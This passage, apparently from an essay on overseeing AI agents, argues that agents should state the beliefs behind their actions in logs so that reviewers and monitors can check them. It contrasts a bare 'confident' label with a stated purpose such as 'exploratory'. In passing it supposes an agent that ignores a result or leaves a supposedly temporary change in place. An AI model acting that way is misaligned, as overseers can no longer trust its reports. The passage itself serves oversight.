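A declaration can also state the belief behind an action. If an agent writes "the job stopped at customer 412" before running a query, a reader of the log can later check that claim against the database. If the repair fails, the reader can see whether the agent was wrong about the customer or made a later mistake. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) discusses structured arguments that connect claims to evidence, so a monitor might one day reconstruct such beliefs, but it would still need the agent's statement to find out whether the agent held them.

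This reply works much better for a stated reason than for the word "confident" alone. An agent that calls an action "confident" claims only that the action is right, so a failed restart shows that the claim was wrong but not which belief was false. With "exploratory", the agent claims a purpose, which a reader can question if the agent ignored the result or left a supposedly temporary change in place.
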